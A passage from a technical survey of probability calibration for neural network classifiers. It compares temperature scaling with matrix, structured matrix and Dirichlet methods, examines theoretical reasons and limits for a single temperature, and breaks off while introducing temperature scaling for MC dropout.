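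In the results table of "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks", temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image classifiers and for none of the four text classifiers. The paper's conclusion that it "outperforms all other methods on the vision tasks" slightly overstates these results. Histogram binning had a lower ECE on Stanford Cars and 20 News. On Reuters, temperature scaling made the ECE slightly worse, although one extra mistake among the 2,189 test documents can change the ECE by nearly as much.

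A better argument for temperature scaling is that its ECE was always within 0.91 percentage points of the best method's in the same test. Vector scaling was up to 1.33 points worse than the best method, and histogram binning up to 4.46. On one CIFAR-100 network, histogram binning raised the ECE from 4.85% to 6.48%.

### Looking at every class, and taming the matrix

ECE measures only whether the predicted class's probability is calibrated, which may favour a method that only adjusts overall confidence. Kull and colleagues also checked the probabilities of the other classes. For example, 30% of the inputs given a 30% chance of being a fox should be foxes. After they applied temperature scaling to a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a statistical test at the 1% level no longer rejected the hypothesis that its confidence was calibrated (p = 0.017), but the same kind of test firmly rejected calibration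 class by class (p < 0.0001). The probabilities for two of the classes were systematically wrong in opposite directions, which no single temperature can correct.

Kull and colleagues also disputed Guo's conclusion that a calibration model with tens of thousands of parameters "will overfit to a small validation set, even when applying regularization". They added a penalty to matrix scaling on the offsets and on the matrix's off-diagonal entries (those that let one class's logit affect another class), and chose its strength by cross-validation. They compared six options, including no correction, on 14 image classifiers. By NLL, penalised matrix scaling had an average rank of 1.64, compared with 3.5 for temperature scaling. By class-wise ECE, a version of ECE that covers every class, their average ranks were 2.71 and 3.71, and plain vector scaling did best with 2.29.

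The ranks make the differences look larger than they are. Penalised matrix scaling had a class-wise ECE of 0.029 on the CIFAR-10 wide ResNet, compared with 0.048 for temperature scaling, but the two were practically tied on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-110, at 0.203 and 0.201. These figures seem to be sums over classes, because the formula in the paper takes an average, which could never exceed 0.02 with 100 classes. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods on the same dataset. Setting the matrix's off-diagonal entries to zero made practically no difference to the NLL for six of the 14 networks but made it worse for the other eight, so some networks have errors that involve pairs of classes.

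*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method that needs no tuning for each dataset. The method first applies temperature scaling, which brings the logits of all networks to a similar scale. Then it fits a matrix that starts as the identity, with separate penalties for the diagonal entries, the off-diagonal entries and the offsets. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as the calibration set grows.

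With the settings from the usage example and 5,000 calibration images, the penalty on the off-diagonal entries has a weight of 90/5,000, or 0.018, for 10 classes and 9,900/5,000, or about 2, for 100 classes. So the method stays close to temperature scaling when there are many classes and few examples.

They tested it on logits that Kull and colleagues had published, so the NLLs from the two papers can go side by side. The last column subtracts the improvements that Berta and colleagues report from the uncorrected NLL:

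| Dataset and network | None | Temperature | Matrix, tuned penalty (Kull) | Structured matrix (Berta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.823 | 0.800 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.358 | 0.209 | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 2.784 | 2.650 | 2.487 | 2.511 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 1.694 | 1.092 | 1.074 | 1.086 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 2.017 | 1.057 | 1.051 | 1.047 |

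Both penalised methods beat temperature scaling in every row, but only slightly for the deeper networks. Across the eight ResNets and DenseNets that Berta and colleagues tested on the two CIFAR datasets, temperature scaling achieved 94% to 99% of the improvement that structured matrix scaling did. It achieved only 29% and 49% for the two LeNets, which were never very overconfident and so had less to gain from a correction for overconfidence.

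The table suggests that most of structured matrix scaling's large lead over the earlier penalised methods in the 2025 paper comes from differences in tuning. Berta and colleagues ran Dirichlet calibration with one fixed penalty, because tuning it on all their datasets would have taken too long. With that penalty, the method raised the NLL of the CIFAR-100 ResNet-110 by 0.400. Kull and colleagues had tuned the penalty and lowered the NLL of the same network by 0.598. The practical advantages of the newer method are that it works with default settings and takes about a seventieth of the time to fit.

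Structured matrix scaling has a clearer lead on tabular data. Berta and colleagues ran 1,365 experiments with seven kinds of model on 65 datasets. Structured matrix scaling lowered the NLL by 0.021 on average, temperature scaling by 0.015 and plain vector scaling by 0.005, while plain matrix scaling raised it by 0.064. When they ranked the methods on each dataset, structured matrix scaling was significantly better than all the others. Temperature scaling was not significantly better than leaving the models uncalibrated.

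Faulty software has made some of these comparisons unfair to temperature scaling. Guo's published code had a convergence problem, which Guo and colleagues have since fixed. In the tabular experiments, it raised the NLL by 0.028, while a sound implementation lowered it by 0.015. A similar problem probably affected a 2019 comparison in which Kull and colleagues also tested 11 mostly non-neural classifiers and ranked temperature scaling well below Dirichlet calibration. For one of these classifiers, naive Bayes, temperature scaling left the NLL exactly unchanged on nine of the 20 datasets they list. One of the nine has 15 classes and an NLL of 4.90. A very high temperature would have lowered that to $\ln 15$, or 2.71, by making every prediction uniform, so the optimiser can't have found the best temperature.

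### Networks that start out better calibrated

Guo's networks date from 2017 or earlier, and some newer networks need less correction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. On ImageNet, the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated before any correction. Two of these, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets rely on.

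They then fitted a temperature to each model on a fifth of the ImageNet validation images. The newer families were still better calibrated than the older ones after this, so their advantage didn't come only from a better overall level of confidence. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

The calibration error left after temperature scaling seems to depend more on the architecture than on the amount of training data. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one ResNet design, BiT, on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest version had ECEs of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. A larger version had ECEs of 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%, with no consistent trend. A single temperature therefore leaves an error of two or three percentage points on some accurate networks, and a method with more parameters might remove part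 of it.

### The largest comparison so far

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of richer methods. It covers dozens of calibration methods and 1,791 dataset-model pairs. The same team invented structured matrix scaling, which performs well in it, but they have published all the predictions and code, so anyone can check the results.

They score each method by how much it lowers the Brier score. Remapping a model's outputs can't lower the refinement error, so any reduction must come from better calibration. If a method throws away useful information, its score suffers. These are the average reductions for problems with more than two classes, multiplied by 100, so higher is better:

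| Data | Pairs | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Dirichlet | Structured matrix | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, older models | 520 | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Tables, newer models | 84 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Images, except ImageNet | 20 | 4.09 | 4.83 | −10.12 | 0.06 | 5.17 | 4.16 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 0.32 | 0.00 | too slow | too slow | too slow | −1.46 |

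Structured matrix scaling beats temperature scaling wherever it can run. For the newer tabular models, however, no method in the benchmark improved the Brier score by more than 0.0003, so the choice hardly matters. Minderer and colleagues likewise found that some recent image models need little correction.

With two classes, Platt scaling on the logits is temperature scaling with one more parameter, an offset that lets it correct a model that predicts one class too often. On 13 image experiments, it lowered the Brier score by 0.034, compared with 0.028 for temperature scaling.

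### Calibration data, classes and metrics

Guo's results roughly indicate how much data an unpenalised matrix needs. Dividing the size of each calibration set by $K(K+1)$ gives the number of examples per parameter. Matrix scaling improved the ECE for all eight networks with 36 or more examples per parameter, including every CIFAR-10 network, and worsened it for all nine with 16 or fewer. CIFAR-100 had one example for every two parameters. With only 17 networks and one data split each, the threshold could be anywhere between 16 and 36, or vary between problems. A good penalty removes the threshold, since a matrix with 10,100 parameters fitted to 5,000 images beat temperature scaling once Kull and colleagues had penalised it.

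The number of classes matters partly because some methods need more parameters when there are more classes. On ImageNet, vector scaling has 2,000 parameters, and on average it didn't improve the Brier score. With penalties it improved the score by 0.0033, compared with 0.0032 for temperature scaling. The best method on ImageNet was ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and a uniform distribution, using fitted weights. It adds only two free parameters to temperature scaling, however many classes there are.

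Correcting each class separately also gets harder as the number of classes grows. Berta and colleagues tried histogram binning on ImageNet with ten equally full bins per class. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, and its top bin holds 10% of all images. Even if that bin contains every image of the class, the corrected probability is only about 1%. A typical image lands in the top bins of around 100 classes, and the corrected probabilities barely distinguish those classes. Average accuracy fell by 74 percentage points.

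Those same classifiers had become nearly useless, yet their ECE improved by 2.8 points because their confidence was now low enough to match their accuracy. Less extreme disagreements between metrics are common. For the older tabular models, isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on both ECE and Brier score but made the NLL much worse, because it can give a class a probability of exactly zero. On ImageNet, ensemble temperature scaling had a better Brier score than ordinary temperature scaling but a worse NLL.

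Even the number of bins can change a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues found that, as classification error increased across the BiT models, ECE after temperature scaling rose with some numbers of bins and fell with others. Extra bins add noise, which raises the ECE of less accurate models more.

The metric also affects how much a method with more parameters seems to offer. In the 20 image experiments, temperature scaling achieved 97% of structured matrix scaling's improvement in ECE but only 79% of its improvement in Brier score. Structured matrix scaling also raised accuracy by 0.8 points, which temperature scaling can't do. People who only need to know how far to trust the predicted class would gain very little from the extra parameters. Those who use the probabilities of all the classes would gain more, if they have enough calibration data or a well-chosen penalty.

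## Why can one parameter be enough, and when is it not?

Temperature scaling makes a network's probabilities exactly right if the logits are wrong only by a common factor. There has to be one positive $T$ such that, for every pair of classes $j$ and $k$ and every vector of logits $z$ that the network produces,

$$\log\frac{P(Y=j\mid z)}{P(Y=k\mid z)} = \frac{z_j - z_k}{T}$$

The left side is the true log-odds of the two classes among inputs with those logits. The right side is the model's log-odds divided by $T$. So the true log-odds have to be proportional to the model's, with the same factor everywhere. With two classes one can picture this as a graph of the true log-odds against the model's, where all the points must lie on a straight line through the origin with slope $1/T$. (If only the confidence has to be calibrated, a weaker condition is enough, because errors in opposite directions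 can cancel among inputs with the same confidence.)

### Inflated logits

The usual explanation for why real networks come close to this line is that overfitting the NLL mostly makes all the logits bigger. If late training only tripled the logits of a calibrated network, a temperature of 3 would fully restore its calibration.

Guo and colleagues have some evidence for this. As they trained a network on CIFAR-100, the entropy of its raw predictions fell steadily and the best temperature kept rising. They also found that vector scaling learned nearly the same factor for every class, and concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". But vector scaling can only fit a straight line for each class, with its own slope and offset, so we can't tell from its factors whether the true relationship is curved.

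A reliability diagram is a better test of whether a single slope is enough, because if the correction needed a curve, temperature scaling would leave some bins too high and others too low. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-110, temperature scaling reduced the largest gap in any of the 15 bins from 35.5% to 4.7%, so a single slope worked at all levels of confidence. On a DenseNet trained on the same data, the largest gap only fell from 21.5% to 19.4%, though one nearly empty bin could produce a gap that large.

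Inflation isn't even necessary for the method to work. In their paper on early stopping, Berta and colleagues analyse a linear model with two equally common classes, whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The model's logit, $u$, then also follows a normal distribution within each class, with mean $m$ for one class, $-m$ for the other, and the same variance $s^2$ for both. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds at logit $u$ are

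$$\frac{(u+m)^2 - (u-m)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2m}{s^2}\,u$$

This is a line through the origin, so $T = s^2/2m$ makes the calibration error exactly zero. Suppose the logits average 6 for cats and −6 for other animals, with a standard deviation of 6. The model is right 84% of the time, and $T = 36/12 = 3$. Before scaling, a logit of 6 gives a 99.8% probability of a cat, but the true probability is 88%.

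The result holds for any weights that do better than chance, even if their direction is far from the best one. Berta and colleagues call $s$ the model's confidence level and $2m/s$ its expertise level. The best temperature is the first divided by the second, which is 6/2 = 3 in the example. If worse weights had halved $m$ to 3 without changing $s$, the model would have been right only 69% of the time and would have needed a temperature of 6. So one divisor can correct overconfidence caused by poorly directed weights as well as by large ones. If one class is more common, or the means aren't opposite, the line generally misses the origin and the correction also needs an offset.

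The proof assumes particular distributions and doesn't show that a deep network's logits follow them. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) studies a model somewhat closer to a real network. The model has two layers, and its first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the last layer. The inputs are Gaussian, there are two classes, and the labels are noisy. The paper derives exact results for the limit in which the numbers of training examples, input dimensions and parameters all grow in fixed proportion.

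The study takes inputs that the model gives a 75% probability and measures the gap between 75% and their average true probability. With almost no regularisation, and just enough parameters to fit every training label, the gap is 25 percentage points, so predictions of 75% are right half the time. With the regularisation that gives the lowest error rate, the model is still overconfident, and the gap peaks around the same number of parameters. Temperature scaling reduces the gap to around 0.1% and removes the peak. An empirical Bayes method, which averages over many settings of the weights, was still slightly better calibrated, but it needs sampling that takes a lot of computation.

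Their theorem also suggests why the correction is very good but not perfect. In the limit, the model's logit and the score that generates the labels have a joint normal distribution centred on zero, so the average score for a given logit is proportional to that logit. This gives the straight line again. But the score varies around its average, and averaging probabilities over this variation bends the line very slightly.

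Clarté and colleagues recommend tuning the model for accuracy and then applying temperature scaling. This gave the lowest test error of the practical methods, and its probabilities were also closer to the best achievable ones on individual inputs. They list Gaussian data and the lack of feature learning as limitations. The second seems more serious, since learning features is most of what a deep network does.

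### One parameter can't fit much noise

Under a standard large-sample approximation, fitting $d$ parameters to $n$ examples by maximum likelihood raises the expected NLL on new data by about $d/2n$ above the best the method could achieve. With 5,000 calibration images and 100 classes, the increase is 0.0001 for temperature scaling and 0.02 for vector scaling, which has 200 parameters. Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, more than there are images, so the approximation no longer applies, but the increase is certainly large. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured a test NLL of 2.56 after matrix scaling and 1.04 after temperature scaling.

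This shows that temperature scaling is unlikely to do harm, but not that it improves calibration. A method that replaced every prediction with a uniform distribution would overfit even less, without being useful. Overfitting explains why matrix scaling does badly without a penalty, since a suitable penalty lets it beat temperature scaling. But it doesn't explain why one parameter achieves most of the available improvement on so many deep networks.

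### The only linear method that never changes a prediction

Mattei and Loureiro approach the question from another direction. Temperature scaling is the special case of matrix scaling, $Wz + b$, where $W$ is $1/T$ times the identity matrix and $b$ is zero. They ask which other choices of $W$ and $b$ leave the top class unchanged for every possible vector of logits, including ties. The answer is none, apart from changes that the softmax ignores. The proof consists of feeding in a few simple vectors:

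1. Set all logits to zero, so that all classes tie. They must still tie afterwards, so all entries of $b$ are equal. The softmax ignores a shift shared by all classes, so $b$ has no effect.
2. Set the logits of classes $i$, $j$ and $k$ to 1 and the rest to 0. Classes $i$ and $k$ tie, so $w_{ii} + w_{ij} + w_{ik} = w_{ki} + w_{kj} + w_{kk}$. Now set only $i$ and $k$ to 1, which gives $w_{ii} + w_{ik} = w_{ki} + w_{kk}$. Subtracting leaves $w_{ij} = w_{kj}$. So in each column $j$, all entries off the diagonal have the same value, $\alpha_j$.
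3. Set all logits to 1. All classes tie again, and this forces the difference $w_{ii} - \alpha_i$ to be the same number, $\beta$, for every class.
4. So $Wz$ equals $\beta z$ plus the same amount, $\sum_j \alpha_j z_j$, for every class. The softmax ignores that amount too, and $\beta z$ is temperature scaling with $T = 1/\beta$. Finally, $\beta$ has to be positive, or a vector with a single 1 would lose its top class.

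Step 2 needs at least three classes, but with two, step 3 is enough. Real logits almost never tie exactly, but the theorem still holds if we only require the linear map to preserve predictions without ties. Because the map is continuous, it must then also keep tied top classes tied.

The theorem shows that temperature scaling is the only linear method guaranteed to preserve every prediction, but not that this guarantee is useful. A temperature of 100 preserves every prediction but badly distorts the probabilities, while a matrix that changes some predictions may improve both calibration and accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers. This makes sense because most of these classifiers' predictions are already correct, so changing them could easily introduce more errors than it fixes.

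The theorem also allows nonlinear methods. For example, another neural network can output a positive number for each input, and dividing that input's logits by this number never changes the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro therefore call their result an argument for nonlinear methods as well as for temperature scaling.

### Maximum entropy and the closest distribution

Two further results pick out temperature scaling as the solution to an optimisation problem. In the one that Guo and colleagues prove, the unknowns are the probability vectors $q_i$ of all $n$ calibration examples. Any vectors are allowed, provided that the average logit they predict equals the average logit of the true classes:

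$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^n H(q_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_k q_{i,k}\, z_{i,k} = \sum_{i=1}^n z_{i,y_i}$$

With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $q_{i,k}$ to zero gives $\log q_{i,k} = \lambda z_{i,k} + \text{const}_i$, so $q_i = \text{softmax}(\lambda z_i)$, which is temperature scaling with $T = 1/\lambda$. The constraint is also the condition for the lowest NLL, so minimizing the NLL gives the same temperature.

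Temperature scaling takes one fact from the labels, the average logit of the true class, and otherwise assumes as little as possible. This principle is attractive, but it means the method uses little of the information in the calibration set. Two sets with the same logits and the same average true-class logit get the same temperature, even if the mistakes fall on different inputs.

The other result concerns a single input. Suppose its prediction $p$ is too confident and we have chosen a target entropy for it. Temperature scaling $p$ to that entropy gives the distribution $q$ with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$, $\sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$, of all distributions with that entropy. This holds if $p$ has a single top class and gives every class some probability. Mattei and Loureiro trace the result back to at least 1978.

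For instance, probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 have an entropy of 0.44. Setting $T = 2$ raises the entropy to 0.83 and gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, at a divergence of 0.160. Mixing in about 34% of a uniform distribution reaches the same entropy with 0.686, 0.190 and 0.123, but the divergence is 0.185. So the temperature makes the prediction less certain with the smallest possible change, as measured by this divergence. With other measures the solution is generally different.

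Neither result guarantees calibration. The second assumes the right entropy is known. Finding it is hard because each input may need a different entropy, and a single temperature cannot set each one separately.

### Different inputs with the same logits

The earlier two-class network, with a logit gap of 4 on every input, shows what can go wrong. Its confidence was always 98.2% and its accuracy was 80%, so the fit gave $T = 2.885$ and a confidence of 80% on every input. Now suppose half of the inputs are daytime photographs, on which the network is right 98% of the time, and the other half are nighttime photographs, on which it is right 62% of the time.

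After the correction, the ECE is zero, but the network is underconfident by 0.18 on every daytime photograph and overconfident by 0.18 on every night-time one. Before the correction, its confidence on daytime photographs was almost exactly right. If a human reviews every prediction with confidence below 90%, they would now have to check all the photographs, even though checking the night-time half would be enough.

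More parameters wouldn't help here, because matrix scaling, isotonic regression and every other method that uses only the logits must give the same output for identical logits. The correction would also need the time each photograph was taken. It could then use a temperature of 1.03 by day and 8.17 by night, which would lower the NLL from 0.50 to 0.38. Statisticians call this difference grouping loss, and in the terms of Berta and colleagues it is part of the refinement error.

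### When the best correction is a curve

In other cases the logits do contain the necessary information, but one temperature can't use it. In their work on structured matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues return to two classes with normally distributed logits and let the variances differ. With means $m_+$ and $m_-$, standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$, and class frequencies $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, the true log-odds at logit $u$ are $au^2 + bu + c$, where

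$$a = \frac{1}{2\sigma_-^2} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_+^2}, \qquad b = \frac{m_+}{\sigma_+^2} - \frac{m_-}{\sigma_-^2}, \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_+\sigma_-}{\pi_-\sigma_+} + \frac{m_-^2}{2\sigma_-^2} - \frac{m_+^2}{2\sigma_+^2}$$

Temperature scaling is right only if $a$ and $c$ are both zero. If the variances are equal, $a$ is zero and Platt scaling is enough. For $c$ to be zero as well, the means, variances and class frequencies have to balance out, and Berta and colleagues see no reason why they should in practice.

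The errors can be large. Take two equally common classes whose logits average 4 and −4, with standard deviations of 2 for the positive class and 4 for the negative one. Then $a = -0.094$, $b = 1.25$ and $c = -0.807$:

| Logit | Model's probability of the positive class | True probability | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.07% | 0.55 |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | none works |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.7% | 1.49 |
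| 10 | 99.995% | 91.0% | 4.31 |

This model is underconfident at a logit of −4 and overconfident at a logit of 4. Above a logit of about 6.7, the true probability falls as the logit rises, because the negative class's logits are more spread out and so make up a growing share of the extreme values.

To see whether this matters outside the example, Berta and colleagues compared corrections with one, two and three parameters in 2,184 experiments, using seven kinds of model on 104 tabular datasets with two classes. These are the average changes, so lower is better:

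| Correction | Parameters | Change in NLL | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | −0.0142 | −0.0018 |
| Platt scaling on the logits | 2 | −0.0154 | −0.0026 |
| Quadratic scaling | 3 | −0.0181 | −0.0034 |

Quadratic scaling ranked significantly better than all the other methods by NLL across the datasets. With little calibration data, the three performed about equally well. Temperature scaling with Laplace smoothing lowered the NLL by 0.0167, so part of the NLL difference between temperature and quadratic scaling comes from how the temperature is fitted, not from the lack of a quadratic term. That term may explain more of the difference in Brier score, because temperature scaling achieved only about half the improvement of quadratic scaling, with or without smoothing.

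With more than two classes, the same argument leads to a quadratic correction with $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters, or just over a million for 100 classes. Berta and colleagues didn't try it, because of the risk of overfitting. If all classes have the same covariance, the quadratic terms cancel and matrix scaling is exactly the right correction.

### Overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that temperature scaling can fail badly when there are many classes and some of them overlap, meaning that the same input could belong to either. They make two sets of assumptions:

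- **The data.** The $K$ classes are about equally common. A fixed fraction of them overlap, each with only a few others, and at least a share $1-\alpha$ of each such class lies in the overlap.
- **The network.** It fits every training example, including those in the overlap, with the labelled class's logit more than $\log K$ above the others and the other logits all within a constant of each other. The labelled class's logit also changes little in a small neighbourhood around enough of the training points.

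They then choose the best possible temperature using the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Even so, the average KL divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities is at least of the order of

$$\left(1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{K}\right)\log K$$

Uniform guessing also has an error of order $\log K$, so they describe the corrected network as asymptotically no better than random.

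A simplified case shows where the error comes from. Suppose two classes, wolf and husky, overlap completely, so that a photograph of either is equally likely to be labelled wolf or husky. The network has memorised its training labels, so on a new photograph it gives a high logit to the label of a nearby training example, say wolf, and zero to every other class. Husky then has the same logit as an unrelated class such as teapot, so the two get the same probability at any temperature. The best temperature gives wolf 50% and divides the rest equally among the other $K-1$ classes, for a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\log(K-1)$ from the true probabilities. With 1,000 classes, husky gets 0.05% instead of 50%, and the divergence is 3.45, compared with 6.21 for uniform guessing.

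In this simplified case the confidence is perfectly calibrated, since the network is 50% sure of wolf and right half the time. So the theorem is compatible with an ECE of zero, and the failure it describes affects people who need the probabilities of all the classes. A matrix could fix this problem by letting a high wolf logit raise the husky logit. In real networks the lower logits often carry information about similar classes, but the assumption that they are nearly equal rules this out when $K$ is large.

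As a remedy, Chidambaram and Ge propose changing the training by using Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples and their labels. This discourages the network from being certain in the region between the examples. They prove that, for a version that blends more than two examples and under extra assumptions about the spacing of the classes, the error stays below a constant regardless of how many classes there are or how much they overlap.

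Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are much less convincing than their theorem. They report that Mixup beat ordinary training with temperature scaling on artificial data and on three image datasets with added label noise. But a very high temperature brings the NLL down to $\log K$, so a properly fitted temperature should rarely do much worse than that. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the reported NLL after temperature scaling is higher than $\log K$. With two almost identical classes, it is 4.30, while predicting 50% every time would give 0.69. The fits probably didn't converge. Chidambaram and Ge followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues, whose published code once had a convergence problem.

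### An open question

Mattei and Loureiro write that the question of why temperature scaling performs so well "remains wide open". They find its success surprising because Berta and colleagues showed that the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases. The straight or nearly straight line in the positive results of Berta and of Clarté follows from their assumption of normal distributions. A full explanation would have to show that training a deep network on real images or text leads to something close to that line. It would also have to predict the exceptions, such as the small LeNets for which temperature scaling achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

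## How is a temperature added to dropout variational inference?

A network trained in the ordinary way has one fixed set of weights. Many other settings of the weights would have fitted the training data about as well, and on an unfamiliar input they may disagree. A Bayesian prediction averages over all of them. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights, $p(w)$, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior, $p(w \mid D)$, which favours weights that explain the training data $D$ well. The probability of class $k$ for an input $x$ is then

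$$p(y=k \mid x, D) = \int p(y=k \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid D)\; dw$$

If the prior and the model are right, these probabilities are calibrated. But nobody can compute the integral for a neural network, because it runs over every setting of what may be millions of weights.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. One picks a family $q_\theta(w)$ that is easy to draw samples from, then adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the KL divergence from $q_\theta(w)$ to $p(w \mid D)$. This seems to require the posterior, which is the thing we don't have. Substituting Bayes' rule gets around the problem:

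$$\text{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\bigr) = -\int q_\theta(w) \log p(D \mid w)\, dw \;+\; \text{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr) \;+\; \log p(D)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it doesn't affect the minimisation. The first term is the expected NLL of the training data, summed over examples, with weights drawn from $q_\theta$. The second penalises $q_\theta$ for moving away from the prior.

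### Dropout as an approximate posterior

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit (one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next) to zero with some probability $r$, the dropout rate, and usually divides the surviving units by $1-r$ to keep each unit's average the same. Most people switch it off after training.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that dropout training already minimises a variational objective, at least approximately. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all the weights that multiply it to zero. So dropout turns a fixed weight matrix $M$ into a random one,

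$$W = M \,\text{diag}(d_1, d_2, \dots), \qquad d_j = 0 \text{ with probability } r, \text{ and } 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The distribution of this random matrix is $q_\theta$, and the entries of $M$ are its parameters. To estimate the first term of the objective, one can draw a single random mask for each training example and compute the NLL, which is what dropout training does anyway. The second term works out to roughly a penalty on squared weights, or in other words weight decay. Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay therefore has an approximate posterior already. (The derivation is for a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model made of layers of random functions, and it assumes dropout before every weight layer.)

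To use this posterior, one leaves dropout on at test time, runs the same input through the network $N$ times with new random masks, and averages the probabilities. With $z^{(i)}$ for the logits of pass $i$,

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}\bigl(z^{(i)}\bigr)$$

This is Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, illustrates what the repeated passes add. Gal showed a digit classifier an image of a 1 and rotated it step by step. Partway round, the network predicted a 5, but over 100 passes its probability for that class ranged from almost 0 to almost 1, so a single pass could have given the 5 a probability close to 1.

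Averaging can also improve accuracy a little. One CIFAR-10 network in the chapter had an error of 7.95% with dropout off and 7.71% with 100 passes. Twenty passes were enough for a clear improvement. Gal saw no improvement on ImageNet.

### Why the average can still be miscalibrated

The approximate posterior $q_\theta$ may match the true posterior poorly. Minimising the KL divergence in this direction penalises $q_\theta$ heavily for giving probability to weights where the true posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing weights where the true posterior has some, so $q_\theta$ is often too narrow. Gal's chapter makes the stronger claim that every variational method underestimates uncertainty unless the true posterior belongs to the chosen family. In its example, MC dropout greatly underestimated the uncertainty when filling gaps in a record of solar irradiance.

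That rule seems too strong for dropout with a fixed rate, which can also be too uncertain. Consider what one unit with value $h$ and weight $m$ contributes to the next layer. With the usual rescaling, the contribution has a mean of $mh$ and a standard deviation of

$$|mh|\,\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}$$

At a dropout rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of a weight is as large as its mean, and at 0.2 it is half as large, however much data the network has seen. A true posterior narrows with more data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) point out in *Concrete Dropout* that at a fixed rate, a network can become less uncertain only by shrinking its weights, but it also needs those weights to fit the data.

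So the dropout rate should be fitted too. One way is to try many rates and keep the one with the best validation score, but each attempt needs a complete training run, and five candidate rates for each of ten layers give almost ten million combinations. Gal and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the vast majority of vision models simply used 0.5.

Concrete dropout learns the rates during training. For this it needs an objective that depends on $r$, and the variational one does. For a layer with $K$ input units and a constant $l$ set by the prior, the penalty is, up to a constant factor,

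$$\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - K\,\bigl[-r\log r - (1-r)\log(1-r)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the entropy of the decision to drop a unit, and it pulls the rate towards 0.5. The penalty counts for less as the dataset grows, so the training loss can then push the rate down. One obstacle remains: a unit is either dropped or kept, and gradient methods can't differentiate through that choice. Gal and colleagues replace it with a number $s$ between 0 and 1,

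$$s = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left(\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right)\right)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. When $t$ is small (their code uses 0.1), $s$ is nearly always close to 1, meaning dropped, or close to 0, meaning kept. But it changes smoothly with $r$. (They call $t$ a temperature as well. It has nothing to do with the temperature that calibrates a network.)

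On artificial data, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 with ten data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On a street-scene task where the network labels every pixel, concrete dropout was about as accurate as a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and better calibrated. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) later used concrete dropout after every convolutional layer, also to avoid searching for a dropout rate.

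Concrete dropout has to be in place when training starts, so it can't be used on a network that is already trained. It also fits the dropout rates to the training data, on which a large network rarely looks overconfident. A temperature avoids both problems because it is fitted after training, on held-out data.

### Dividing every pass by a temperature

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019), in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, put the temperature inside the average:

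$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{z^{(i)}}{T}\right)$$

Fitting $T$ works as it does without dropout, except that dropout stays on while the calibration set runs through the network. All passes use the same $T$, chosen to minimise the NLL of the probabilities averaged over the passes.

They tested this on three image classifiers with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer, 25 passes per image and 5,000 calibration images. These are the ECEs on the test set in per cent, with 15 bins:

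| Dataset and network | Dropout off | MC dropout | Dropout off, with temperature | MC dropout, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
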